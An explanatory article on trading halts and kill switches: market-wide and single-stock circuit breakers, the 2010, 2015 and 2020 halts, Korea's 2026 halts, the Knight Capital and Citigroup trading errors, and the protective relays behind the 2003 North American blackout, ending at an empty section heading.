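Collars must be able to widen, or a stock that really had lost a third of its value might never reopen. PolicyRisk's *Nasdaq Adds Price Protections for Stock Trading Halts* describes a 2025 rule that widens them in steps for stocks that Nasdaq has halted. The collars start 10 per cent either side of the last sale price, then widen by another 10 percentage points after the first extension and by 20 at each extension after that.

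### Who holds these halts

The exchanges wrote both sets of rules with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises brokers, and the SEC approved them. A committee with one representative from each exchange and one from FINRA administers LULD. The listing exchange has little discretion over a halt under these rules. One exception is the straddle state. If the best bid for the $100 stock is $94 and the best offer is $96, the bid is outside the bands, so nobody can sell to that bidder, but the stock is not in a limit state, so the fifteen-second clock does not start. In that state, the listing exchange may declare a pause if it judges that trading is abnormal.

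The listing exchange also controls the restart. Other exchanges could once resume trading on their own after ten minutes. An amendment covered in the Federal Register (2017) made them wait for the listing exchange, however long it took. This prevents trading from reopening at different prices on different exchanges, but if the listing exchange's computers fail, nobody can trade. The amendment therefore included a separate procedure for setting a reference price when a technical fault prevents the listing exchange from producing one.

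Under section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act, the SEC can also suspend trading in a single security for up to ten business days, or all trading on an exchange for up to ninety calendar days. The wider suspension takes effect only if the President does not disapprove. These powers cover emergencies that price thresholds are not designed for, such as an attack on the exchanges' buildings or networks.

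### Two halts on 6 May 2010

Share prices had been falling all day on 6 May 2010 because of the European debt crisis. Shortly after 2.30 pm they dropped by more than a further 5 per cent within minutes. The market-wide circuit breaker did not trip, but two narrower mechanisms did, apparently with different results.

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) runs the market in E-mini S&P 500 futures, contracts whose value follows the index, and its software can pause trading to prevent a chain of automatic sales. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the US futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and SEC), explains how this works. Many traders leave stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down to the next trader's level and set off another. CME's software checks the waiting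 orders and pauses trading if the latest price would start a chain of sales that moved the price more than six points. Six points was about 0.6 per cent of the low on May 6, which CME Group gives as 1,056.

The pause began at 2.45.28 pm, when the contract was at that low, and lasted five seconds. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but could not complete a trade (IFM, 2011). Prices rose when trading resumed.

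The other mechanism was at the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), which temporarily slowed trading in a stock after a sharp move so that more buyers could arrive. Many other venues traded the same stocks without slowing down. Some market participants told the regulators that impatient sellers' orders went to those venues, where there were fewer buyers, and pushed prices down further. Others said the slowdown helped because it attracted buyers who absorbed some of the selling. The NYSE had slowed trading in Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture, and their shares kept falling after the futures had started to recover, according to CME Group, which had an interest in showing that its own market was not to blame.

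About 86 per cent of securities never fell as much as 10 per cent below their 2.40 pm price, but a few traded at one cent. These extreme prices came partly from stub quotes, token bids that dealers post to satisfy a rule and don't expect anyone to accept. The NYSE slowdown can't be the main reason for the worst falls, because about 70 per cent of the securities that fell by 60 per cent or more were exchange-traded funds, and nearly all of those were listed on a different exchange, NYSE Arca. In the minutes before 2.40 pm, two exchanges had stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca because it was responding too slowly, so traders there may have lost access to buyers in another way.

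The evidence that the five-second pause worked is better but still thin, since prices might have turned without it. The pause was harder to escape than the NYSE slowdown because the E-mini contract traded only at CME. A seller who wanted to avoid the pause had to switch to a different product, and IFM puts trading in the leading fund that tracks the same index at about an eighth of the E-mini's volume. When a product trades at many venues, a halt at one can send the selling to the others unless they halt as well.

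An LULD pause applies on every exchange, but an exchange can still halt trading alone when only its own systems have problems. PolicyRisk's *NYSE National Fine-Tunes Trading Pauses* covers a 2025 rule under which NYSE National, a small exchange, may declare an "operational halt" that does not bind the others. During the halt, the exchange cancels the orders waiting on its books and rejects new ones, so traders know to send them elsewhere.

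### August 2015: halts that spoiled other prices

The shares of an exchange-traded fund trade like a company's, but their value depends on the securities the fund holds. Dealers keep the share price close to the value of those securities. If the fund is cheaper than its holdings, they buy the fund and sell the holdings, which pushes the prices together. They can do this only when they can see prices for both and trade both.

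InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* recounts the SEC's findings about the morning of 24 August 2015, after fears about China's economy had sent markets down around the world. Safeguards against a disorderly opening kept nearly half of the securities held by exchange-traded funds from starting to trade on time on the NYSE. With no current prices for the holdings, fund prices fell steeply and hit their own price bands. There were 1,278 limit up-limit down (LULD) halts that day, mostly in exchange-traded products. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* puts the number of those products at 327.

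This was a cascade in the sense used for power grids, because delays meant to protect stocks created the conditions for halts in funds. Missing stock prices don't explain everything, though. PowerShares QQQ, a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100, was also extremely volatile, even though its stocks are listed on Nasdaq, where the NYSE's opening delays did not apply.

The delays could also have disabled the market-wide breaker, because the index that triggers it is out of date when the prices in it are delayed. S&P Dow Jones Indices later began calculating the S&P 500 from prices on all exchanges. The MWCB Working Group thinks this change probably made the index more accurate before the halts of 2020.

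Another change dealt with stocks that don't trade in the opening auction. LULD used to take the midpoint between their opening bid and offer as the first reference price. In a thin market that midpoint can be meaningless. If the only bid for a $99 stock is $60 and the only offer is $100, the midpoint is $80, the 5 per cent bands are $76 and $84, and the stock can't trade at $99. Amendment 10 replaced the midpoint with the previous day's closing price. Hughes found in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* that trading pauses fell by more than 75 per cent after the change. The bands stayed as wide as before, so the amendment removed many false stops without making the mechanism less sensitive, which is rarely possible. However, the lower count doesn't establish that every avoided pause was unnecessary.

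### Four halts in March 2020

As COVID-19 spread, the market-wide breaker tripped four times in eight trading days, each time at Level 1. It had tripped on only one earlier day since 1988.

| Date | Halt began | Day's low, from previous close | Day's close, from previous close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9.34.13 am | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9.35.44 am | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9.30.01 am | −12.18% | −12% |
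| 18 March | 12.56.17 pm | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The halts worked well mechanically. They reached all of the more than 9,000 stocks and funds on American exchanges, and the options exchanges stopped trading in about 900,000 contract series. After each halt, every S&P 500 stock reopened within fifteen minutes of the scheduled time.

CME was slower because it did not subscribe to the stock exchanges' data feeds. Its staff learned of each breach on a conference call that the NYSE had opened in advance, and stopped the futures by hand about a minute later. About 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. CME let those trades stand, but the options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the halts. A firm that had hedged between futures and options during that time could have kept its futures trade and lost its options trade.

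The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. The group consisted of representatives of the exchanges and FINRA, who had written the rules, with advisers from firms such as BlackRock, Citadel Securities and Jane Street. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective*, from the exchanges' trade body, the World Federation of Exchanges, is similarly favourable.

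The main evidence that the halts calmed prices is that quoted prices fluctuated less after the reopening auctions than before the halts. But three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, and the working group notes that the first fifteen minutes of the day are often the most volatile. Prices would probably have settled somewhat anyway. The halt on 18 March avoids this problem because it came at midday, after a gradual fall of about two hours. On that day the index dropped further after trading resumed and recovered only later. None of this is evidence against the halts, but without comparable days on which the exchanges let trading continue, it's hard to conclude that they calmed prices.

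The halt on 16 March came one second after the opening, when most S&P 500 stocks had not yet traded on their listing exchanges. A task force of exchanges, regulators and trading firms considered starting the breaker at 9.45 am or using a higher threshold for the first few minutes. It decided against both, partly because news in a future crisis might break at the opening and give traders no time to prepare. CME made two changes that the task force proposed. It widened its overnight limit on index futures from 5 to 7 per cent, so that futures prices could show whether a Level 1 halt was coming, and it now reopens the futures five minutes before stocks to give the auctions a reference price. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, by the trading firm Optiver, notes that no coordinated halt rules cover the hours before the opening and calls for extending them to those hours.

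The working group also found that a common cause could disrupt all calculation of the index. S&P Dow Jones Indices calculates it separately in New Jersey, Chicago and London, but the company owns all three centres and there is no fully independent backup. The group called this a single point of failure and recommended that a separate organisation also calculate the index. The company said it intended to arrange this.

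### Do traders rush to beat the halt?

Traders know which thresholds trigger a halt. If they expect one, they may sell early to avoid being stuck with their shares, and their selling may cause the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, 2024) models a market that closes when prices fall too far. Its investors disagree about how fast dividends will grow, and the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares. While the market is open, optimists can sell gradually as prices fall and so keep their debts covered. Once it closes they can't sell, and prices may be much lower when it reopens. For example, an investor who has put $100 of savings and $300 of borrowed money into shares loses all the savings if prices drop by a quarter overnight.

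Optimists therefore have to cut their borrowing before the closure, and the price must fall far enough for the pessimists to buy the shares. As the price approaches the threshold, volatility rises, trading surges, and a halt becomes more likely than it would be if investors ignored the rule. In the model, circuit breakers reduce welfare when investors trade mainly to share risks, but can increase it when many are betting on mistaken beliefs.

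A fifteen-minute halt is much less dangerous to a borrower than a closure until the next day, so this mechanism should be strongest near a threshold that ends trading. In 1997 the second American threshold, which would close the market for the rest of the day, was only 200 points below the first. Many people in the industry believed this added to the selling after the first halt lifted.

China repeated the arrangement in January 2016. A 5 per cent fall in the CSI 300 index halted trading for fifteen minutes, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule. It did so again on 7 January, when the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the breaker that evening. Each time, the drop from 5 to 7 per cent took only minutes once trading resumed. Investors had other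 reasons to sell that week, but that speed fits the model well.

Studies of individual stocks disagree on whether price limits have a magnet effect, drawing prices towards them. Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay (2003) found that prices on the Taiwan Stock Exchange accelerated towards the upper daily limit, but found only weak evidence of acceleration towards the lower one. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where reaching a limit led to a short auction. These results are consistent with traders minding a long restriction more than a brief one, though the two markets differ in many other ways.

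In 2016 a subcommittee advising the SEC cited China's experience in proposing to raise the American Level 1 threshold from 7 to 10 per cent. Markets Media reported that the subcommittee thought selling pressure grew as the market approached the first threshold. The MWCB Working Group disagreed after March 2020. It pointed out that the index fell 6.07 per cent on 11 March without reaching 7, and that on the four halt days it fell well past 7 per cent before reversing. This suggested that approaching the threshold had not added to the selling. The one person who belonged to both groups agreed with the working group.

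This reply is weaker than it looks. Level 1 can trip only once a day, so traders had no reason to rush to sell ahead of it once the halt was over, and a further fall then is little evidence of whether they rushed beforehand. On three of the mornings, the market opened already close to the threshold, which left little time for a rush. The remaining evidence is the slow fall of 18 March, the near miss of 11 March, and the afternoon of 16 March, when the index came within a percentage point of Level 2 and turned back. These cases suggest that any pull from a fifteen-minute halt is modest. The working group drew no conclusion about the 20 per cent threshold, which ends trading for the day and has never been reached in the American market under these rules.

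### Korea's repeated halts in 2026

At 9.03 am on 6 November 2026, the Korea Exchange halted its main market for twenty minutes after the KOSPI index fell more than 8 per cent. It was the exchange's tenth circuit breaker of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

South Korea's circuit breaker has thresholds at falls of 8, 15 and 20 per cent in the KOSPI index (Xinhua, *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs*, 2026). The first two bring a twenty-minute halt followed by a ten-minute auction, and the third closes the market for the day. When the breaker tripped on 28 July, the index had been down by more than 8 per cent for over a minute. The same one-minute wait would have delayed the American halt of 16 March 2020 during heavy selling.

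Korea also has a more selective halt, called a sidecar. It suspends only program trading, in which computers place orders automatically. On the main market, program trading stops for five minutes when KOSPI 200 futures stay down by at least 5 per cent for a minute, according to The Korea Times' *KRX activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). The exchange used the sidecar on 5 November, the day before the tenth circuit breaker.

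Pausing program trading has not always prevented a full halt. On 28 July sidecars on both of Korea's main stock markets preceded the full halt. On 15 October the smaller market, KOSDAQ, had a sidecar and then a circuit breaker in the same session, and closed more than 7 per cent down. The next day it rose so fast that the exchange suspended program trading again, this time to slow the buying (The Korea Times, *KRX issues buy-side sidecar amid KOSDAQ's sharp increase*, 2026).

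## Brokers that must be able to stop their own algorithms

Even Korea's sidecar stops sound trading programs along with faulty ones. A broker can stop one program or one customer while everyone else keeps trading. It also handles an order before any exchange does, so it can block a mistaken order before anyone trades against it.

American regulators have required brokers to keep such controls since July 2011. A year later Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, took roughly 45 minutes to stop one of its own programs and lost more than $460 million.

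### The old code at Knight Capital

Knight's order router, called SMARS, took in customers' orders and sent smaller orders to exchanges to fill them. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, traces the failure to an old function of the router called Power Peg. Originally, a counter stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, it moved the counter to another point in the router's code without testing whether Power Peg would still stop.

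In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for an NYSE programme for small investors' orders, due to begin on 1 August. Knight intended this code to replace Power Peg and reused the yes-or-no marker, or flag, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight didn't require a second person to check the technician's work, and nobody did. The flag now started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

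When the market opened at 9.30 am on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders for each flagged customer order and did not stop. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that record never reached the router. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74.

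Knight's staff then tried to repair the router by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers started running Power Peg too. The previous version contained the fault, so going back to it spread the problem, though this is a sensible first response when a fault follows an update.

### Who could have stopped it

The SEC's findings give part of the timeline. *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No 'Off' Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012) gives trading volumes. Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that describes the exchange's calls based on unnamed sources.

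| Time | Sign of trouble | Who could have acted | Why the orders continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.01 to 9.30 am | 97 automatic e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled" | Knight's technicians | Knight had not designed the e-mails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them |
| From 9.30 | Large positions building up in an internal account | An automatic limit, or the senior staff who saw the positions | The account's limit had no link to the router, and staff couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from |
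| About 9.35 | Unusual price swings in dozens of stocks | NYSE officials | They telephoned Knight, several times, before deciding to cut it off |
| After the first calls | Orders still flowing | Knight's managers and technicians | They looked for the cause with the router still connected |
| 9.58 | NYSE volume at six times its recent average | Knight, or each exchange for its own market | Volume then fell sharply and was near normal by 10.15 |

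The internal account had a limit of $2 million. At the morning's average rate, Knight built up about $148 million of positions a minute, so an automatic stop at that limit would have triggered within a second. It might also have triggered on ordinary days, since the account held several kinds of temporary position, but even a limit a hundred times higher would have ended the episode in under two minutes. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies of one trading group but had not built one for the router.

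Knight's staff had to rely on a monitoring screen that gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. They also looked for the fault before stopping the orders. IEEE Spectrum's *New Insights into Knight Capital Trading Snafu* cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that they went through eight sets of software. They did not need to know which one was at fault to disconnect the router, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect. Knight also had a reason to hesitate, because a market maker, which matches buyers with sellers, can't switch off as readily as other high-speed traders, as Fortune's *Why Knight won't be the only one* (2012) points out.

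The NYSE could tell within minutes that something was wrong, but not whether Knight intended the orders. Cutting off a broker of that size by mistake would have left its customers unable to trade through it. The router was also sending orders to several trading venues, so the NYSE could have stopped only some of them. It isn't clear who finally stopped the orders. The Journal's sources say the exchange decided to shut Knight off, while the SEC writes that Knight stopped sending them. The index-based circuit breaker didn't help because Knight was buying about as much as it sold.

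Popper (2012) put the cost of the delay at about $10 million a minute. If the NYSE had cut Knight off when it first called at 9.35, it would probably have prevented most of the loss, because volume was still climbing then. Mistakenly cutting Knight off for five minutes would also have harmed the firm and its customers, but far less.

### The broker's switch and the exchange's

SEC Rule 15c3-5, which Knight broke, deals mainly with orders that haven't yet left the broker. The broker must have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, that have the wrong price or size, or that look like duplicates. According to the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions, so a customer can't raise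 its own limit.

A broker with the legal duty to stop an order can still, in practice, leave that decision to someone else. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists firms that used an outside vendor's or trading venue's tools without understanding them, and firms that let a venue set their financial thresholds.

The rule also requires a yearly review and a certificate from the chief executive. Before August 2012, Knight's reviewers had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Its chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, but did not certify that it complied. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

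European law also covers orders that a firm has already sent. Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires every investment firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel immediately "any or all of its unexecuted orders" on any or all venues, which the regulation calls "kill functionality". Under the same regulation, a firm that lets clients send orders under its name must be able to block or cancel those orders.

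The words "any or all" require selectivity as well as speed. The firm must be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order, or it could only cancel everything. One firm asked whether it had to connect its systems so that a single button would cancel every order in every kind of asset. The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Kill functionality* (2017) restated the duty as an ability to cancel the orders immediately. Article 12 requires that result and does not mention a button.

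*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, from the European Commission, gives exchanges a similar power to cancel a member's unexecuted orders, but only when the member asks because it is technically unable to do so, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the exchange or a regulator has ordered a suspension. Knight's flood of repeated orders looks like the second case, although an exchange would first have had to conclude that the orders were errors.

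Each control stops only part of the problem. Suppose a faulty algorithm has 1,000 unfilled orders on each of three exchanges and sends 100 more every second. If the broker's pre-trade limit blocks the new orders, other traders can still fill the 3,000 already waiting. If the broker cancels those without stopping the algorithm, the algorithm replaces them in thirty seconds. If one exchange acts alone, it cancels its own 1,000 orders, but the algorithm keeps trading on the other two. Only the broker can act across all three exchanges, so an exchange's switch is mostly useful when the broker is slow, confused or cut off from its own system.

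American exchanges moved towards such a backstop after Knight's failure. In September 2012, four exchange groups said they would watch for unusually high volumes from their members and put kill switches in place, according to Markets Media. Its *SEC Addresses Market Technology* describes one proposal that would have halted a broker whose trading volume passed a set threshold. At an SEC meeting that October, everyone supported kill switches but could not agree on how to build them, according to *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*, a summary by SIFMA, the securities industry's trade body. The SEC's chairman asked whether a "blunter but simpler" tool would be better. The panellists wanted several thresholds, and time for an explanation before the switch was triggered.

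Firms that feared being halted by mistake had reason to make that request, but the NYSE had given Knight time to explain on 1 August, and Knight had spent it looking for the fault. In December, *Written Statement of Joseph Mecane* (Mecane, 2012), by the NYSE's head of American equities, still listed kill switches among the safeguards that would "possibly" come.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Ten years after Knight's failure, Citigroup's London trading arm had many more automatic blocks, and most of them worked. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a British public holiday, a trader there wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for their value. This created a basket worth $444 billion, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024).

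A missing price feed hid the mistake. The box that the trader used to check the basket's value normally multiplied the number of units by the index price, about $7,684. Without the feed, the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which was the figure the trader expected. The missing data also weakened a second check, because the warning about the basket's total value appeared without a figure.

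At 8.56 am the software showed 711 warnings in one pop-up window, with only the first 18 lines visible. Sixty-five came from hard blocks, which a trader can't override, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms. The trader dismissed the other 646 by clicking once on "Override soft warnings", without scrolling down. A second window showed the value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

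| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered it by mistake | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks stopped these orders | 58 | $248bn |
| Trading algorithm did not accept these | 7 | $7bn |
| Automatic controls suspended these after they began trading | 242 | $163bn |
| No control had suspended these when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Citigroup sold this before the cancellation | parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

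Citigroup sold only 0.3 per cent of the mistaken basket, but that was still 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. The share was small partly because of the blocks and partly because the algorithm was spreading its sales over the whole day, which left people time to notice. Even so, within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4 per cent below its previous close, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

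A limit on the whole basket would have prevented all of this. London's hard limit was $2 billion for each order, so 349 orders could have totalled almost $700 billion without breaching it. Citigroup's New York desk had had a basket limit since 2013, which was $4 billion in 2022. Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff raised that percentage from 5 to 15 in March 2020 because markets had become more volatile, and nobody reviewed it afterwards. The control suspended eight orders, and the FCA found that it would have suspended more at 5 per cent.

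The teams responsible for watching for errors did not stop the order either. The team that monitored the bank's own orders was on leave and had handed over to a team that normally watched clients' orders. That team did not escalate the 284 alerts about oversized orders, and telephoned other desks to find out why the market was falling. A third team, whose software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, sent an e-mail about the problem twenty minutes after the trader had fixed it. The trader had noticed an unexpected position on a risk screen at 9.07 and cancelled the order at 9.10, after several attempts.

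The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30 per cent discount for settling. The PRA had criticised the firm's trading controls repeatedly since 2018. It also faulted Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time, even though an order passes through several. Better internal tests would still be incomplete because, as Fortune reported after Knight's failure, only live trading can show a firm how its software interacts with thousands of other firms' algorithms.

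### What cancelling leaves undone

Kill functionality applies to unexecuted orders and can't undo trades, and Knight's router had completed nearly 1,500 trades a second. Shutting off an algorithm stops a trading firm's positions from growing, but the firm still gains or loses money on them with every change in price. Knight had to get rid of $6.65 billion of positions, and Goldman Sachs bought them at a discount. The NYSE cancelled trades in only six of about 148 affected stocks, according to IEEE Spectrum's *“Technology Issue” Roils Stock Market*. Cancelling more would have shifted losses to the firms on the other side of the trades, some of which may already have made further trades based on the first ones.

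Stopping an algorithm can create a new risk. Suppose a bank buys $100 million of shares from a client and its algorithm is selling index futures to offset them. If someone cancels the futures orders when half of them have traded, the bank is left with $50 million of unhedged shares, and a 2 per cent fall costs it $1 million. To be safe, the bank needs a balanced position, which may require more trading.

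Citigroup had a similar but smaller failure in May 2018. A client wanted to move 3.5 million shares of one company between banks, so Citigroup had to buy and sell the same number at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff saw only the rejected purchase, split it in two and got an order for 2 million shares into the closing auction. They found the rejected sale after the auction had ended. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The exchange's limit had worked correctly on each order, but neither it nor Citigroup's monitoring software linked the two orders.

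Restarting raises the same problem of who knows enough to decide. At Citigroup, the team that monitored the bank's own orders had the authority to release suspended orders back to the market. On 2 May 2022 the stand-in team was doing that job, and it hadn't yet connected the falling market with a Citigroup order. Until the trader cancelled the order, a mistaken release could have put some of the $163 billion back on sale.

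Knight removed the faulty software, but its customers decided for themselves when to resume sending the firm orders. Two large brokerages, TD Ameritrade and Scottrade, said on 3 August that they had done so. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported that day that E\*Trade had not.

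## Relays that act alone: the North American blackout of August 2003

Citigroup's trader had fourteen minutes to find and cancel a mistaken order, but a short circuit on a high-voltage power line can wreck equipment within seconds. Grid companies therefore let a relay disconnect the line without an operator's approval. The relay measures conditions at one end of the line and can trip the line's circuit breakers in less than a tenth of a second. It generally has no information about the rest of the grid.

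On 14 August 2003, relays disconnected one power line after another in northern Ohio, and the failure spread across parts of eight American states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. Parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the American cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) found that the relays that most accelerated the failure's spread had all operated according to their settings.

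### Measuring distance with voltage and current

The most common type of relay on transmission lines is the distance relay. It continuously divides the voltage at its end of the line by the current to get the apparent impedance, measured in ohms. Each kilometre of line adds a roughly fixed number of ohms, so when a short circuit occurs, the apparent impedance shows how far away it is.

Take an invented 345-kilovolt line, A, which is 100 kilometres long and has an impedance of 0.4 ohms per kilometre. A relay at its western end measures 20 ohms for a short circuit halfway along and 40 ohms for one at the eastern end. There, a substation connects A to a second line, B, which runs a further 80 kilometres, so the far end of B is 72 ohms from the relay. Engineers might give the relay these three zones:

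| Zone | Reach | What it covers | Delay before tripping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 ohms | First 80 per cent of A | None |
| 2 | 48 ohms | All of A and the first 20 km of B | About 0.3 seconds |
| 3 | 80 ohms | All of A and B | 1 to 2 seconds |

Zone 1 stops short of the end of A because small measurement errors could make a fault just inside B look like one on A. If a fault occurs 90 kilometres along A, the eastern relay trips immediately because it is only 10 kilometres away, and the western relay trips after its zone 2 delay.

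Now suppose the fault is on B, 50 kilometres past the substation. The western relay on A measures 60 ohms, which is in zone 3, so its timer starts. But B has its own relay at the substation, which measures 20 ohms and trips B at once. The fault current stops, the timer on A resets, and A stays in service. If B's breaker sticks, A's relay trips after a second or two and cuts off the fault from further away. Engineers call this arrangement time grading. It provides selectivity without communication between the relays, because each needs only its own measurements and a clock.

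The first reset is often automatic too. Most faults on the North American grid are temporary, so many breakers reclose within about half a second. If the fault remains, the relay trips the line again. After repeated failures, the line locks out.

### When load looks like a fault

The relay divides voltage by current even when there is no fault, and a heavily loaded line has a high current and often a low voltage. For a line at voltage V that carries total power S, the current is proportional to S/V, so the apparent impedance is V²/S. At its full 345 kilovolts and a load of 1,000 megavolt-amperes (MVA), line A has an apparent impedance of about 119 ohms, well outside the 80-ohm reach of zone 3.

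If the load rises to 1,300 MVA and the voltage falls to 90 per cent, the apparent impedance is about 74 ohms, which is inside zone 3. Either change alone would leave it outside zone 3, at 92 ohms with only the higher load and 96 ohms with only the lower voltage. But the two tend to happen together, because losing a neighbouring line adds load to A and lowers the voltage.

Time grading doesn't prevent a relay from tripping on heavy load. A fault on B disappears when B's relay clears it, but a heavy load is still there two seconds later, so the timer runs out and the relay trips a line that has no short circuit.

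The example compares only the size of the impedance. Many relays also use the angle between voltage and current, which differs between a fault and ordinary load. Reactive power sustains the magnetic fields in motors and transformers but does no net work. It tends to rise on a strained grid, and it makes ordinary load harder to distinguish from a fault.

An overloaded line is at some risk because its wires heat up, stretch and sag. But it can often carry the extra load for many minutes, which gives someone time to reduce it.

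### Three lines and three trees

FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron, lost its control-room alarms shortly after 2.14 pm on 14 August, when the alarm software stalled. The server running the software failed at 2.41 pm. The software moved to a backup server, still stalled, and the backup failed thirteen minutes later. Automatic messages alerted the company's computer staff to the server failures. They restarted the first server at 3.08 pm and saw that its programs were running, but did not ask the control room whether the alarms had come back. The alarms were still not working, and the operators did not know they had lost them.

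Four of the area's main 345-kilovolt lines then tripped within an hour or so.

| Time | Line | Load, share of emergency rating | Reason for the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.05.41 pm | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% | Short circuit through a tree |
| 3.32.03 pm | Hanna–Juniper | 88% | Short circuit through a tree |
| 3.41.35 pm | Star–South Canton | 93% | Short circuit through a tree |
| 4.05.57 pm | Sammis–Star | About 120% | Heavy load and low voltage, no short circuit |

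The first three trips were correct, and overgrown trees caused all three. The Star–South Canton line touched its tree three times that afternoon, and each time the current burned back the branches and the line reclosed, until it locked out. Each relay removed only its own faulty line, but the power that line had carried moved to the others, a shift that time grading does not account for. From 3.39 pm, the smaller 138-kilovolt lines beneath the main network also overloaded, sagged and tripped.

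### The authority to cut off customers

After the first line tripped, FirstEnergy's grid could no longer withstand the loss of certain other equipment without overloading. Industry rules gave its operators thirty minutes to correct this, but the second line tripped after twenty-six.

Load shedding, or deliberately disconnecting customers, was the measure most likely to work. The Task Force calculated that cutting 500 to 1,000 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before 3.41 pm would have prevented the later Sammis–Star trip, though perhaps not the loss of Star–South Canton, which was already touching a tree. Just before the Sammis–Star trip, the necessary cut had grown to 1,500 megawatts, still only about one-fortieth of the 61,800 megawatts of demand in the area the blackout affected.

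FirstEnergy's dispatchers had the authority to shed load, and the responsibility to do so under the policies of the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry body that wrote the grid's operating rules but could not then enforce them. The Midwest ISO (MISO), the reliability coordinator for 37 local control areas, lacked the necessary authority over FirstEnergy because the company had not signed MISO's agreement with transmission owners. The Task Force concluded that MISO should have issued directives anyway.

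FirstEnergy's operators did not shed load because for most of the afternoon they did not know they needed to. Their alarm software had stopped, and FirstEnergy had no alarm for that failure, so the control room looked much as it would have with a healthy grid. Its neighbour American Electric Power telephoned at 2.32 pm and again at 3.19 pm about a trip on Star–South Canton. FirstEnergy's operator replied that he had seen no sign of trouble, and American Electric Power dismissed its own relay's record as a "fluke". The Perry nuclear plant called three times about disturbances. FirstEnergy's operators, some of whom sat in separate rooms, rarely shared such clues, and for a while they thought the trouble was on another company's system.

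MISO's computers received data showing that the breakers on the Harding–Chamberlin line had opened, but displayed it as a change in breaker status and did not link it to the loss of the line. MISO's staff did not discover that the line had tripped until that evening.

American Electric Power recognised an overload on the Star–South Canton line at 3.35 pm. It asked PJM, the reliability coordinator for its own area, to arrange a 350-megawatt cut in scheduled power sales across the region. Such cuts usually take thirty to sixty minutes to work, and the line locked out within seven minutes. Even with more time, the cut would have done little, because most of the power on the line was serving local customers.

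Around 3.45 pm FirstEnergy's shift supervisor told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system. Twenty minutes remained, but the company never declared an emergency. It had few breakers that could disconnect customers by remote control, and its plans for disconnecting them mainly covered power shortages, when crews would go out and switch off districts in turn. The operators had no simulator training for emergencies, and the company had no automatic scheme to shed load when voltage fell. The operators never got as far as deciding whether to black out part of Cleveland, so it is unclear whether they would have been willing to.

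### From Ohio to New York in five minutes

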